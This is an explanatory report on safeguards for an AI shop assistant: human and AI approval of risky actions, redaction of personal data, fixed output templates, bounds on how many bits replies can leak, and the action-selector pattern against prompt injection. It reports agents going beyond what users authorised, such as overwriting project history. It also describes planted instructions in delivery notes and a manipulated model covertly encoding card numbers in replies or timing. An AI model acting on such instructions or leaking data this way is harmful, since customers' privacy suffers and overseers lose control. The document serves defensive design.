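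This evidence is about requiring a second check, and it doesn't show that a genuinely independent check is useless. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, makes this argument in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepts that high-quality studies are lacking but still supports using independent double checks selectively.

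Much of this should transfer to approving an AI's actions. In both settings, nearly every request is fine, the reviewers are busy, and the record shows two approvals whether or not anyone checked the request. But a nurse mostly compares a drug with a prescription, while Lena has to judge whether a refund is justified, so there is more room for two people to make different mistakes. A wrong dose is also rarely designed to look right, whereas a manipulated agent may present a persuasive case. Finally, a gateway can hide Maya's answer from Lena until Lena has decided, which is hard to arrange at a bedside.

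Breast screening is a closer model for independent review. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The second reader generally finds some cancers that the first missed. Both readers examine the image itself rather than a colleague's description, and later tests often reveal whether they were right. A shop approver who sees only the assistant's summary lacks both advantages. The comparison therefore supports showing approvers the original evidence, but it can't be used to predict how many bad refunds a second approver would catch.

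### What might reduce the misses

The most common proposal is to send people fewer approval requests. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who must approve every irreversible action will end up rubber-stamping, and that a system should ask only about software whose behavior nobody has verified. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest using rules to block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and asking a person only about the rest. The shop's thresholds already do this for refunds. Neither paper tests its proposal on people.

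The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the idea, but Yan's study gives reason not to rely on it. One group wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. These people had chosen to be asked, so they may have been more willing to say yes. But even counting the actions their "never" rules blocked, 60% of the unrequested actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. People who have set rules may assume that whatever still reaches them is safe, although Yan didn't test that explanation. It is also hard to generalize from a cut from 18 prompts to 11 to a developer who sees hundreds.

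A gateway shouldn't reduce prompts by automatically allowing actions that someone has often approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Independent review is supported more by theory than by trials. The hospital studies show that primed checks add little, but they don't establish how much a strictly independent check would add. The shop can easily try one by having the gateway hide each decision until both are in. Maya and Lena would then discuss the case only if they disagreed, though the gateway can't stop Maya from messaging Lena beforehand.

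Giving reviewers different sources of information should also lower the correlation, because both then can't be misled by one false document. Maya might start from the café's photographs and Lena from the payment history. The shop shouldn't hide evidence from either of them, though. It is safer to show both the whole file and make each responsible for checking a different original record. If each saw only half the file, their misses might become less correlated but more frequent. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, both would miss 11.1% of bad requests, only slightly better than the 12% with p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

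More information has drawbacks if people can't use it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents that operate a screen. Supervision improved outcomes, but participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and became less aware of manipulative features on the websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues report that it helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

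Reviewers also need time. In the programming study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time they took to fix the defect, so a compulsory delay wouldn't necessarily produce the same benefit. In Hossain's study, reviewers were faster with the screen that stated the combined effect than with the full log, and no less accurate, which suggests that they need to spend the time examining evidence rather than looking for it.

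Reviewers can't be relied on to ask for more time when they need it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects that had a confidence rating. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. There were few such cases, but the pattern suggests that an obvious failure keeps people alert only briefly.

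The timing of the approval prompt may matter too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of 48 participants preferred it. Neither result shows whether users missed fewer errors.

### An AI as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can be much better than an inattentive person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model decides whether each risky action may run. When Anthropic gave the model the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, the model blocked 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the model and the testers disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table are calculated from those results by subtraction.

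| | AI blocked | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the AI or the testers could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the AI alone. Both missed 110 commands, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their errors were independent. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands overall. They caught an even smaller share of the commands that the AI missed, refusing 5% of those compared with 15% of the ones it blocked.

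Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test for an AI. Anthropic also tried an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted. That version missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes in that test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the AI reviewer.

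The reviewer in auto mode itself uses a kind of quorum rule. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and the same model then reasons about each flagged action at length. The reviewer blocks an action only if both steps flag it.

| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both steps | 17% | 0.4% |

As with the human quorums, requiring two objections spares more good requests and lets more bad ones through.

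Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can persuade it. This removes one way for the two models to make the same mistake, but both are versions of Claude interpreting the same user's words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A second model reading the same request could easily make the same error, even if another company had trained it, whereas asking the user what they meant would provide new information.

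Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If an AI and a person both review an action, the system needs a rule for whose decision prevails when they disagree. In Yan's study, an AI reviewed the 18 actions beforehand for one group and prompted the user to decide on 10, including all seven unrequested ones. Users still approved the unrequested actions 46.1% of the time. For large refunds, the shop could let an AI reviewer's objection block the request until Maya and Lena have each checked the original records, and never count the AI's approval as one of the two required.

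## How does deterministic redaction work, and what does it miss?

Maya and Lena can review a few large refunds a day, but nobody can approve every sentence the shop's assistant writes. A reply can do harm even when there is no action to approve, for example by giving Ana the phone number on Ben's order. For text, a gateway therefore relies on redaction, the automatic removal or replacement of sensitive parts.

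Suppose the assistant drafts this email to a courier: "Please collect the machine from Rosa Marsh, 12 Harbour Street, phone 412-555-0148. She paid with card 5500 0000 0000 0004." The courier needs the name, address and phone number but not the card number, so the shop's rule for couriers removes only card numbers.

### From draft to delivery

The gateway handles the draft in four steps:

1. Detectors search the text. Each returns spans, meaning the start, end and type of every sensitive item it finds.
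2. The gateway resolves overlaps, because two detectors may mark the same characters.
3. It replaces each remaining span.
4. It delivers the result and writes a log entry.

*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) defines redaction narrowly, as replacing each item of personal data with a label and leaving every other word unchanged. This makes a redactor easier to test than a program that rewrites the text, because any change other than these replacements is a fault.

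Redactors can leak personal data when detected spans overlap. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares four redactors that sort spans by starting position, with the longer first in a tie, and skip any span that overlaps one already accepted. In "rosa.marsh@cafe.example", a name detector might mark "rosa" and an email detector the whole address, and the redactor keeps the longer span. But a name detector sometimes runs over a line break. If "Andre Kowalczyk" is followed on the next line by "4521 Maple Ave", and the detector marks "Andre Kowalczyk 4521" as a person, that span starts before the address, so the redactor would skip the address and leave "Maple Ave" in the text. Yashwant and colleagues prevent this by cutting every name at the line break. A more general solution is to merge overlapping spans and replace everything they cover.

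The log should record the type of item redacted, the rule that matched and the rule's version, but not the item itself. Otherwise, a card number removed from an email would still be stored in the log. Storing a digest instead gives little protection for short values such as ten-digit phone numbers, because a computer can calculate the digests of all ten billion and find the match.

### Known values, patterns and checksums

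The simplest detector is a list of exact values. The gateway can search each reply for the passwords, staff phone numbers and customer records that the shop has on file. Yashwant and colleagues use this method for the name of the person whose résumé the system is processing. Their redactors search for the full name and for each part of it with at least two characters, ignoring capitals, so they find both "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" at the top of a page and "Andre" further down. However, for a customer called Will Page, the same rule would also remove the ordinary words "will" and "page". The method also misses names that nobody has recorded, such as the name of the neighbour who takes in Rosa's parcels.

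A pattern, or regular expression, describes an item's form instead of its value. A US Social Security number, for example, has groups of three, two and four digits joined by hyphens. Patterns can also depend on nearby words. Yashwant and colleagues replace a date only when it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", which leaves employment dates in place but would miss "born on 17 April 1991". Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit from Microsoft, has a broader detector that marks every date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that only 50.78% of the items Presidio marked as birth dates were birth dates.

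Patterns also have to suit the country and the layout of the text. Garza and colleagues note that a pattern for US phone numbers does not fit British ones. Unusual spacing is easier to handle, because a gateway can convert the text to a standard form before searching it. *PerceptFence* (2026) presents a prototype for assistants that view a user's screen, and the prototype's fixed rules include this step. Even so, the paper claims only a "reduction of sensitive exposure".

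Some numbers contain a checksum, a digit or two calculated from the rest. Payment cards use the Luhn check, which for 5500 0000 0000 0004 works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Here this changes only the 5 at the far left, which becomes 10.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so the 10 becomes 1.
3. Add up all the digits: 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, as the others are zeros.
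4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit passes the check, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If the shop's courier uses random 16-digit tracking numbers, a pattern without the check would remove all of them, and adding the check would reduce that to about 10%.

The check can also make the gateway miss a mistyped card number. If Rosa ends hers with a 5 by mistake, the total is 11, so the number fails the check and the gateway leaves it in the text, even though it differs from her real number by only one digit. International bank account numbers have a stricter check, which about one in 97 random numbers passes, but Social Security numbers have no such check.

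### Models that find names

Names have no fixed form, so redactors usually find them with a named-entity model, a program trained on text in which the names of people, places and organisations are already marked. With the same version and settings, the model normally marks the same words each time it processes a given text, so a gateway that uses one can still be deterministic, but the model follows no rule that anyone could read and verify.

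In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem using Presidio, which combines patterns with such a model. They made up their examples based on the kinds of failure they had seen in real chats.

| Name missed | Name found |
|---|---|
| hey olivia | hey Olivia |
| Hi Alex | Hi Alex, |
| I am Lam | i am Lam |

The missing capital might explain "olivia", but "I am Lam" is the more correct sentence and still fails.

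A reviewer can read the pattern for Social Security numbers and work out exactly what it will match, but can only test a model that detects names by trying examples. Testing on examples falls short of the complete testing that Anderson's panel required. A new version of the model may also give different answers, so the shop should keep using one version and repeat its tests before upgrading.

### What to put in the gap

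Once the gateway has found an item, it can replace it in several ways.

| Method | "Rosa Marsh rang from 412-555-0148" becomes |
|---|---|
| Masking | REDACTED rang from REDACTED |
| Numbered placeholders | PERSON_1 rang from PHONE_1 |
| Invented values | Clara Dunn rang from 412-555-0193 |

Masking reveals the least, but it makes a longer text hard to follow because everyone in it has the same label. Numbered placeholders let a reader or a model tell people apart. For this reason, *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which describes a gateway for requests to outside models, gives repeated values the same placeholder. This works only if the system recognises the repetition. In the design by Yashwant and colleagues, the same man becomes PERSON_1 when the text says "Andre Kowalczyk" and PERSON_2 when it says only "Andre".

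Replacing sensitive data with invented values keeps the text natural. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used this method for a public collection of 400,000 scanned documents, of which 15,956 contained sensitive personal data. Invented values also help when the redactor misses a real Social Security number, because a reader can't tell it from the invented ones. This works well for research data, but in the shop's email, an invented phone number would lead the courier to call a stranger.

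Placeholders and invented values are reversible if the gateway keeps a table of the originals. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* that reversible redaction suits text that is sensitive only in transit, when both ends need the originals. In the shop, the gateway could give the model EMAIL_1 instead of Rosa's address. The model would then call send_email with EMAIL_1 as the recipient, and the gateway would insert the real address just before the call runs. The model's provider would never receive the real address.

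The table is as sensitive as the original text, so the shop has to protect it and delete it when the conversation ends. The gateway also has to check who will receive each value it restores. If a reply to Ana contains a placeholder for Ben's phone number, restoring the number automatically would leak it to her.

### Text that arrives piece by piece

*Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) notes that when an assistant sends a reply in pieces, the reader may see part of it before any check has covered it. The card number in the email, for example, has 19 characters, including three spaces. If the gateway releases each character as soon as it arrives, the reader already has 15 digits when the last one completes the pattern. To prevent this, the gateway has to hold back the latest 18 characters. When another arrives, it checks all 19. If they form a card number, the gateway replaces them all. Otherwise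 it releases the oldest character and waits for the next.

In general, to catch a pattern of at most L characters, the gateway has to hold back L − 1 characters. It has to hold one more if the rule must also confirm that no further digit follows, so that it doesn't cut a card number out of a longer number. The delay is only a few words, and a gateway can shorten it by immediately releasing text that can't be the start of a match. A model that detects names needs more context. Garza and colleagues give the example of "Jordan", which may be a person or a country, and the words that show which is meant may come later in the sentence.

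Some patterns have no maximum length, such as "everything between these two markers on one line". *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) shows that no fixed hold-back is enough for these. Frost's monitor keeps a compact record of every partial match and withholds the piece of text that completes a forbidden pattern. Its decisions matched those of a full rescan in all 101,653 test cases, which were based on the rules in use at Frost's company. But it also blocks the rest of the reply and can't retract text already sent. That may be acceptable for a forbidden combination of words, which is harmless until it is complete, but it could be too late for a card number because some of the digits may already have been sent.

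### A comparison on résumés

Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup measured how much a name-detection model adds to redaction with lists and patterns. They generated 100 synthetic résumés, each with nine values to remove and six business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. They tested four designs, all of which had the applicant's name in advance.

| Design | Values caught | Median time per résumé |
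|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, with extra patterns for addresses and birth dates | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Name model without Presidio, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The pattern-only design missed 100 of the 900 values, and all 100 were referees' names. A name such as "Greta Fontaine" is not on the list of known names and has no distinctive form for a pattern to match. A pattern for any two capitalised words would catch it, but would also catch job titles and company names.

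The extra time hardly matters, because the slowest design added only 0.41% to the 9.12 seconds that a typical model call took in the comparison.

The three perfect scores came from an easy test. The list already covered the applicant and the patterns covered the addresses and numbers, which left little for the model to find except the referee. The generator chose each referee from five names and always used the same layout. The 100 successes therefore show only that the model could recognise five names in one position. All designs kept all 600 business terms, but the ones with a model needed a list of exceptions, because the model labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

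Yashwant and colleagues expect redaction to miss some details in real text, which is longer and more varied than the text they tested. They also tested redaction on prompts sent to a model, not on its replies. A reply may mention people from any record the assistant has opened, so supplying all their names in advance is harder than supplying one applicant's.

### Counting documents instead of items

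Recall, the share of sensitive items that a detector finds, does not measure how many documents are safe. The redactor had 88.9% recall, but all 100 résumés still contained a person's name.

Suppose a better redactor finds 99% of items and its misses are independent. The chance that a résumé with nine items leaks at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%

Misses are often not independent, as the referees' names show. The table shows how many of 100 résumés would leak if the same number of misses were distributed among them in three different ways.

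| How the misses fall | 99% recall | 88.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| In as few résumés as possible | 1 | 12 |
| Independently | About 9 | About 65 |
| In as many résumés as possible | 9 | 100 |

Patterns tend towards the bottom row when every document contains the same kind of item they can't detect. One completely illegible scanned document would have the opposite effect.

Longer documents would leak even more often. With 100 independent items per document and 99% recall, 63% of documents would leak at least one item. Even with nine items per document, the redactor would need a recall of about 99.9% to keep leaks to one document in 100. The shop should measure the share of replies that are completely clean. It should also measure recall for each type of item, because missing a card number is worse than missing a first name.

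### Results on real and varied text

Detectors miss some Social Security numbers even though the numbers have a fixed form. Larson and Leach tested four commercial and open-source detectors on 1,773 of their real scanned documents. Of the documents containing a Social Security number, Presidio found 97%, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Errors in converting the scans to text may account for some of the misses, but the differences between products are large. All four products also failed to detect seven of the eleven types of sensitive data that Larson and Leach wanted to remove. They ended up marking the documents by hand.

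A redactor can remove too much and still miss personal data. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 real mathematics tutoring sessions that the tutoring company had already redacted with Presidio and some rules of its own. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 3,015 (64.9%) contained at least one that was wrong. For example, Presidio had labelled the digits of a division as a driving licence number, and 99% of its redactions of that type were mistakes. It had also left 159 names in the chats.

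The company couldn't share the original text, so the researchers used a language model to infer from the context what each redaction had covered, and they checked a sample. Names that both Presidio and the language model missed would not be in the count of 159.

Zhou and colleagues then filled the gaps with invented values and ran several redactors on the result. Precision is the share of a redactor's removals that were justified.

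| Redactor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, with two different name models | 23–25% | 75–78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages were mathematics | 89% | 76% |

The large language model did not find noticeably more personal data than Presidio, but it damaged far less of the lesson. Another language model had helped to create the correct answers, which may have somewhat favoured the model being tested. The shop's messages are full of order numbers, prices and dates, so the shop could expect similar damage from a general-purpose redactor. It could reduce the damage by using only the detectors it needs, as in the courier rule.

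Recall also varies with the type of personal data and whether it is written out in full. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio handled email addresses perfectly but found only 52–62% of locations. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Presidio found 23% of the items written out in full and 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. On the most sensitive types, which include health and religion, Presidio found 7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

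Those figures are low partly because Presidio has detectors for only a few of the 51 types. It would do much better for a company that needs to redact only card numbers and email addresses, but it can't be relied on to remove personal data in general.

Specialised models smaller than Claude fall in between. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports a comparison in which its model found 72% of personal data items in legal text and 68% in medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 64–67%, but only about a quarter of what it removed was personal data.

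### When people disagree about what is sensitive

All these scores require one correct answer for each item, but whether an item should be redacted often depends on context. The courier needs Rosa's phone number, but another customer must not have it. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by marking 200 varied documents, most adapted from real ones, and dividing the sensitive items into those that a redactor must always remove and those whose removal depends on context.

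Eighty-five people then redacted passages from some of the documents. They removed 89.4% of the items in the "always" group and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but removed only 47.7% of the context-dependent items. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any, which suggests different views of privacy more than carelessness.

The benchmark's score rises when a redactor removes mandatory items and falls when it removes harmless text. Removing a context-dependent item does not lower the score if the redactor covers it cleanly. On the full set, the best large language models averaged 0.71 out of 1, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On the smaller set that people also redacted, the best models reached 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions 0.77. Neither people nor models came close to a perfect score, even though the scoring leaves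 out most of the disagreement.

The shop has to settle such disagreements itself by deciding who may receive a customer's phone number and writing a fixed rule for each kind of recipient. The gateway can then choose the rule from the recipient's identity and apply it consistently, without judging the text.

### What the remaining text gives away

Removing every name, address and number may still leave a person identifiable. Suppose a redacted complaint reads "PERSON_1 runs the café in the old lighthouse and won last year's barista championship." The gateway has applied its rules correctly, but anyone can still identify the person with a web search.

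AI agents can now do this kind of search on a large scale. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked agents to identify the person in each of 822 anonymised interview transcripts, which were synthetic but contained public facts about real people. Even without web search, open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people. Wen and Li also masked names and similar items in a sample of the transcripts, but at least one of the attacking models still identified the person in 85.3% of cases.

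That figure counts a success by any of several attackers, so each one alone would have done less well. The people also had a public record that attackers could search, unlike most of the shop's customers. The result therefore doesn't mean that 85% of redacted support messages are traceable, but it does show that masking gives weak protection to people with an unusual job or history. A rule could also remove job titles and places, but the championship would remain, and removing every distinctive detail would leave little worth reading.

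Rules that match the form of text can also miss facts that people word in many ways. If a customer tells the shop that she has diabetes, the gateway can remove "diabetes" and "diabetic" from messages to the courier. The assistant might then write, "Please come before noon, as she has to eat soon after her insulin." The courier still learns that she has diabetes, although neither word appears. The shop could add "insulin" to the list, but the next message might mention only that she tests her blood sugar. Arunagiri and colleagues explain that rule-based methods need a separate pattern for each wording, so the number of patterns grows quickly with the range of sensitive subjects.

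Sometimes phrases are sensitive only in combination. In one of their examples, the dimensions of a plot of land become sensitive when they appear with its location or a contract. Larson and Leach made a similar judgement about names. They left names in place because most of those in their documents were harmless, but removed the birth dates and Social Security numbers that would make a name useful to a fraudster.

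A language model can recognise some of these cases because it takes account of meaning. But its decisions may vary from one day to the next, and even the best model in the test by Vats and colleagues missed 23% of the most sensitive items. For the courier, it is simpler for the shop to send only an address, a phone number and a collection time in a fixed form, with no sentence in which the assistant could mention insulin.

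## What do fixed output templates add?

An output template is a fixed message with at most a few blanks, such as a collection notice with room only for an address, a phone number and a time. The gateway composes the message, and the model supplies only the values for any blanks. With redaction, the model composes the message and the gateway removes whatever it recognises as sensitive, so anything it doesn't recognise goes out, as with a blocklist. A template is closer to an allowlist because it delivers only what its author built it to contain.

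### Four degrees of restriction

Suppose the shop has refunded the $89 kettle on order 4471 and wants to tell the customer. The shop can restrict the message in four ways, listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Restriction | What the model supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema | An order number, an amount and a sentence of explanation | Wrong numbers, and anything at all in the sentence |
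| Schema with listed values | A status and a reason, each from a short list | The wrong status or reason |
| Template filled from the shop's records | The choice of template | The wrong template, or an error in the records |
| Complete fixed replies | The choice of one reply out of 16 | The wrong reply, or none that fits |

A data schema lists a message's fields and the type of each, such as number or text. On its own it protects little, because a text field can hold Ben's phone number as easily as a reason for a refund. The shop would still need redaction for that field.

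A filled-in template might read "We have refunded $89.00 for order 4471." The gateway takes the order number from the issue_refund call it has just run and the amount from the payment record, so the model cannot write $98 by mistake. The gateway can also withhold the message until the payment service confirms the refund. But a database is a safe source only for fields that outsiders can't write to. If the template included the delivery note, the message would repeat whatever an outsider had typed there.

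Fixed replies with no blanks to fill in can't mention the $89, but someone at the shop can read all 16 before the assistant goes live. Anderson's panel wanted a mechanism small enough to test completely, and a list of 16 sentences is one of the few parts of an AI system small enough to test this way.

### Enforcing a schema

One way to enforce a schema is to prevent the model from producing anything else. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe it, software sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others:

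p(token | text so far, schema) ∝ p(token | text so far) × v

Here v is 1 if the schema allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the status must be "issued" or "refused". The model gives "issued" a probability of 30%, "refused" 10% and other words, such as "unclear", the remaining 60%. After the adjustment, "issued" has 75% and "refused" 25%. The output will be a permitted status even though the model most probably had no clear answer, so the shop should add "unsure" to the list.

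Constrained decoding happens while the model generates text, so a gateway that uses an outside provider's model can apply only the constraints that provider supports. In tests by Lee and colleagues, only OpenAI's service could enforce formats other than JSON, a common format for structured data.

A gateway can validate any model's finished output by checking it for missing fields, wrong types and unlisted values. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) gives an example schema in which every name a model finds in a question must have one of five types: person, place, organization, concept or other. If the output fails the check, the program sends the model a message and lets it try again. A gateway also needs a limit on retries and a standard reply for when they run out.

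The shop should validate output even if its provider promises constrained decoding. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a test of constrained decoding software, found that every such framework has limits in translating schemas into reliable constraints. A framework may accept a schema without an error and still allow output that violates it. The schema can also have gaps, because the JSON Schema standard permits fields that a schema doesn't mention unless its author explicitly forbids them.

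### Valid forms with wrong values

A schema check can confirm that a meeting's duration is a number, but not that it is the right number. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt alone specified the format, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes. Retrying after failed validation wouldn't have helped, because every entry passed.

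Larger models make such errors too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, scored 99.3% for valid output but only 46.9% for getting every value in a record exactly right. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong if the answer is "American", and the company behind the benchmark has its own model in the ranking. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that valid output is correct. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately.

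This is a reason for the shop to fill the template's blanks directly from its records rather than have the model copy the values in. When the model has to supply a value, the gateway can check it against the record before the message goes out.

### How much information a reply can carry

A fixed list of templates has a known length, so it limits how much a manipulated model could leak through its replies, whereas free text has no useful limit.

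Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, explain the idea with a password check, which has to reveal whether a guess was right. If the password is a random 64-bit string, one check reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because nearly every guess is wrong. A check with two possible answers can reveal at most one bit on average, and it does so when both answers are equally likely.

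In general, a choice among N replies carries at most log₂(N) bits. Let S be everything the model has read and R the reply it chooses. The information that R gives about S is:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂(N)

H(R) is the reader's uncertainty about which reply will arrive, and H(R | S) is the uncertainty left for someone who already knows S. Uncertainty can't be negative, so H(R) − H(R | S) is at most H(R). H(R) is itself at most log₂(N), which it reaches when all N replies are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on measuring leaks in software, proves the same limit.

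With 16 possible replies, each reply carries at most 4 bits, so 1,000 replies carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. If each reply also includes an eight-digit reference number that the model can choose freely, that field has 100 million possible values and adds log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits, per reply. The field adds no bits if the gateway copies the number from the verified order, because the model can't choose the digits.

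| Reply | Limit for one reply | Limit for 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 fixed replies | 4 bits | 500 bytes |
| The same, with eight digits chosen by the model | 30.6 bits | 3,822 bytes |
| The same, with eight digits from the verified order | 4 bits | 500 bytes |

The last row is for a gateway that determines the order from the customer's sign-in session. If the model can instead pick any of a customer's four orders, that choice adds at most 2 bits. If it can pick any order in the shop, the gateway might work as designed and still fill the gap with another customer's details, which is a worse problem than the extra bits.

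Fixed replies can still leak private data, even if each carries only a few bits. A 16-digit card number has 15 free digits and a check digit, which makes about 50 bits. 13 fixed replies could carry that much if the model encoded the number and the reader knew the code. Capping the number of replies per customer would limit the risk further. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether Ben has diabetes if the shop carelessly has one reply for people with diabetes and another for people without it.

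The same reasoning applies to text that enters a model. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft rank outputs by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a value from a fixed list, to free text. Their system can let an isolated model read an untrusted email and return only a yes or no, which limits the email's influence on the next action to 1 bit. A policy may allow that risk for some actions, but it would be unwise to allow it when that bit decides whether to pay $4,000.

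N also has to cover everything the reader can observe, including whether a reply arrives at all. If a model could delay its replies and a reader could tell eight delays apart, 16 replies would become 128 distinguishable signals, and the limit would rise from 4 bits to 7. Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network messages out of their analysis. The shop could release each reply after a fixed interval, which reduces the timing channel but makes the assistant slower. It should also build each message afresh from the permitted values, so that the model cannot control the spacing or the order of the fields.

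### The action-selector pattern

An assistant can choose actions from a fixed list in the same way. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives the results. A customer-service assistant might only be able to send customers a link to their last order, or direct them to the password or payment settings. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with gaps for the model to fill.

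Because no results return to the model, instructions hidden in a delivery note can't reach it, but the model also can't use those results to choose its next step. For the kettle, it could only select "refund a damaged item". Ordinary code would have to find the order, compare $89 with the $100 threshold, issue the refund and fill in the reply. This is feasible for a shop with a few common requests. For an assistant that searches a user's files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the pattern loses most of the benefit of using a language model, because developers have to write all the commands in advance.

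They also consider a furniture retailer's chatbot that compares each message with an allowlist of requests customers might reasonably make, and runs a listed request only if the message is similar enough to it. This would help against what they call a "screenshot attack", in which someone persuades a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes the result. But the chatbot will turn away customers whose sensible requests nobody foresaw. Unusual wording can also mislead the model that measures similarity, although the worst outcome should then be that the chatbot runs a listed request the customer didn't make.

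### What a required format does to answer quality

Researchers have mostly measured how formats such as JSON affect performance on hard reasoning problems, and the results depend heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy fell for all six open-weight models, by between 0.9 and 8.7 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy, or improved, when the format was specified only in the prompt.

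Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON reduced the accuracy of one of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 88.7% to 52.5% on difficult mathematics, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. The two results for Haiku are probably compatible, because Fan used only the hardest category of problems and a form that required a complete worked solution with its steps verified. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its answers hit the length limit. On competition problems, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell only from 128 to 121 correct answers out of 133.

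Letting the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the form recovers most of the lost accuracy. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 54.3% when it reasoned inside the form, 82.0% when it filled in the form afterwards and 89.0% with no form. Forcing a model to answer immediately through a tool call worked worst, leaving GPT-4o mini no room to reason and cutting its accuracy from 60% to 10%. A gateway can easily let the model reason in ordinary text first, then discard that text and deliver only the final choice.

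The software that enforces the format also matters. With constrained decoding, GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.2 points on mathematics in JSON but lost 59.4 in XML, another data format. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constrained decoding helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4, a large model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. The shop would have to test its own combination of model, provider and format.

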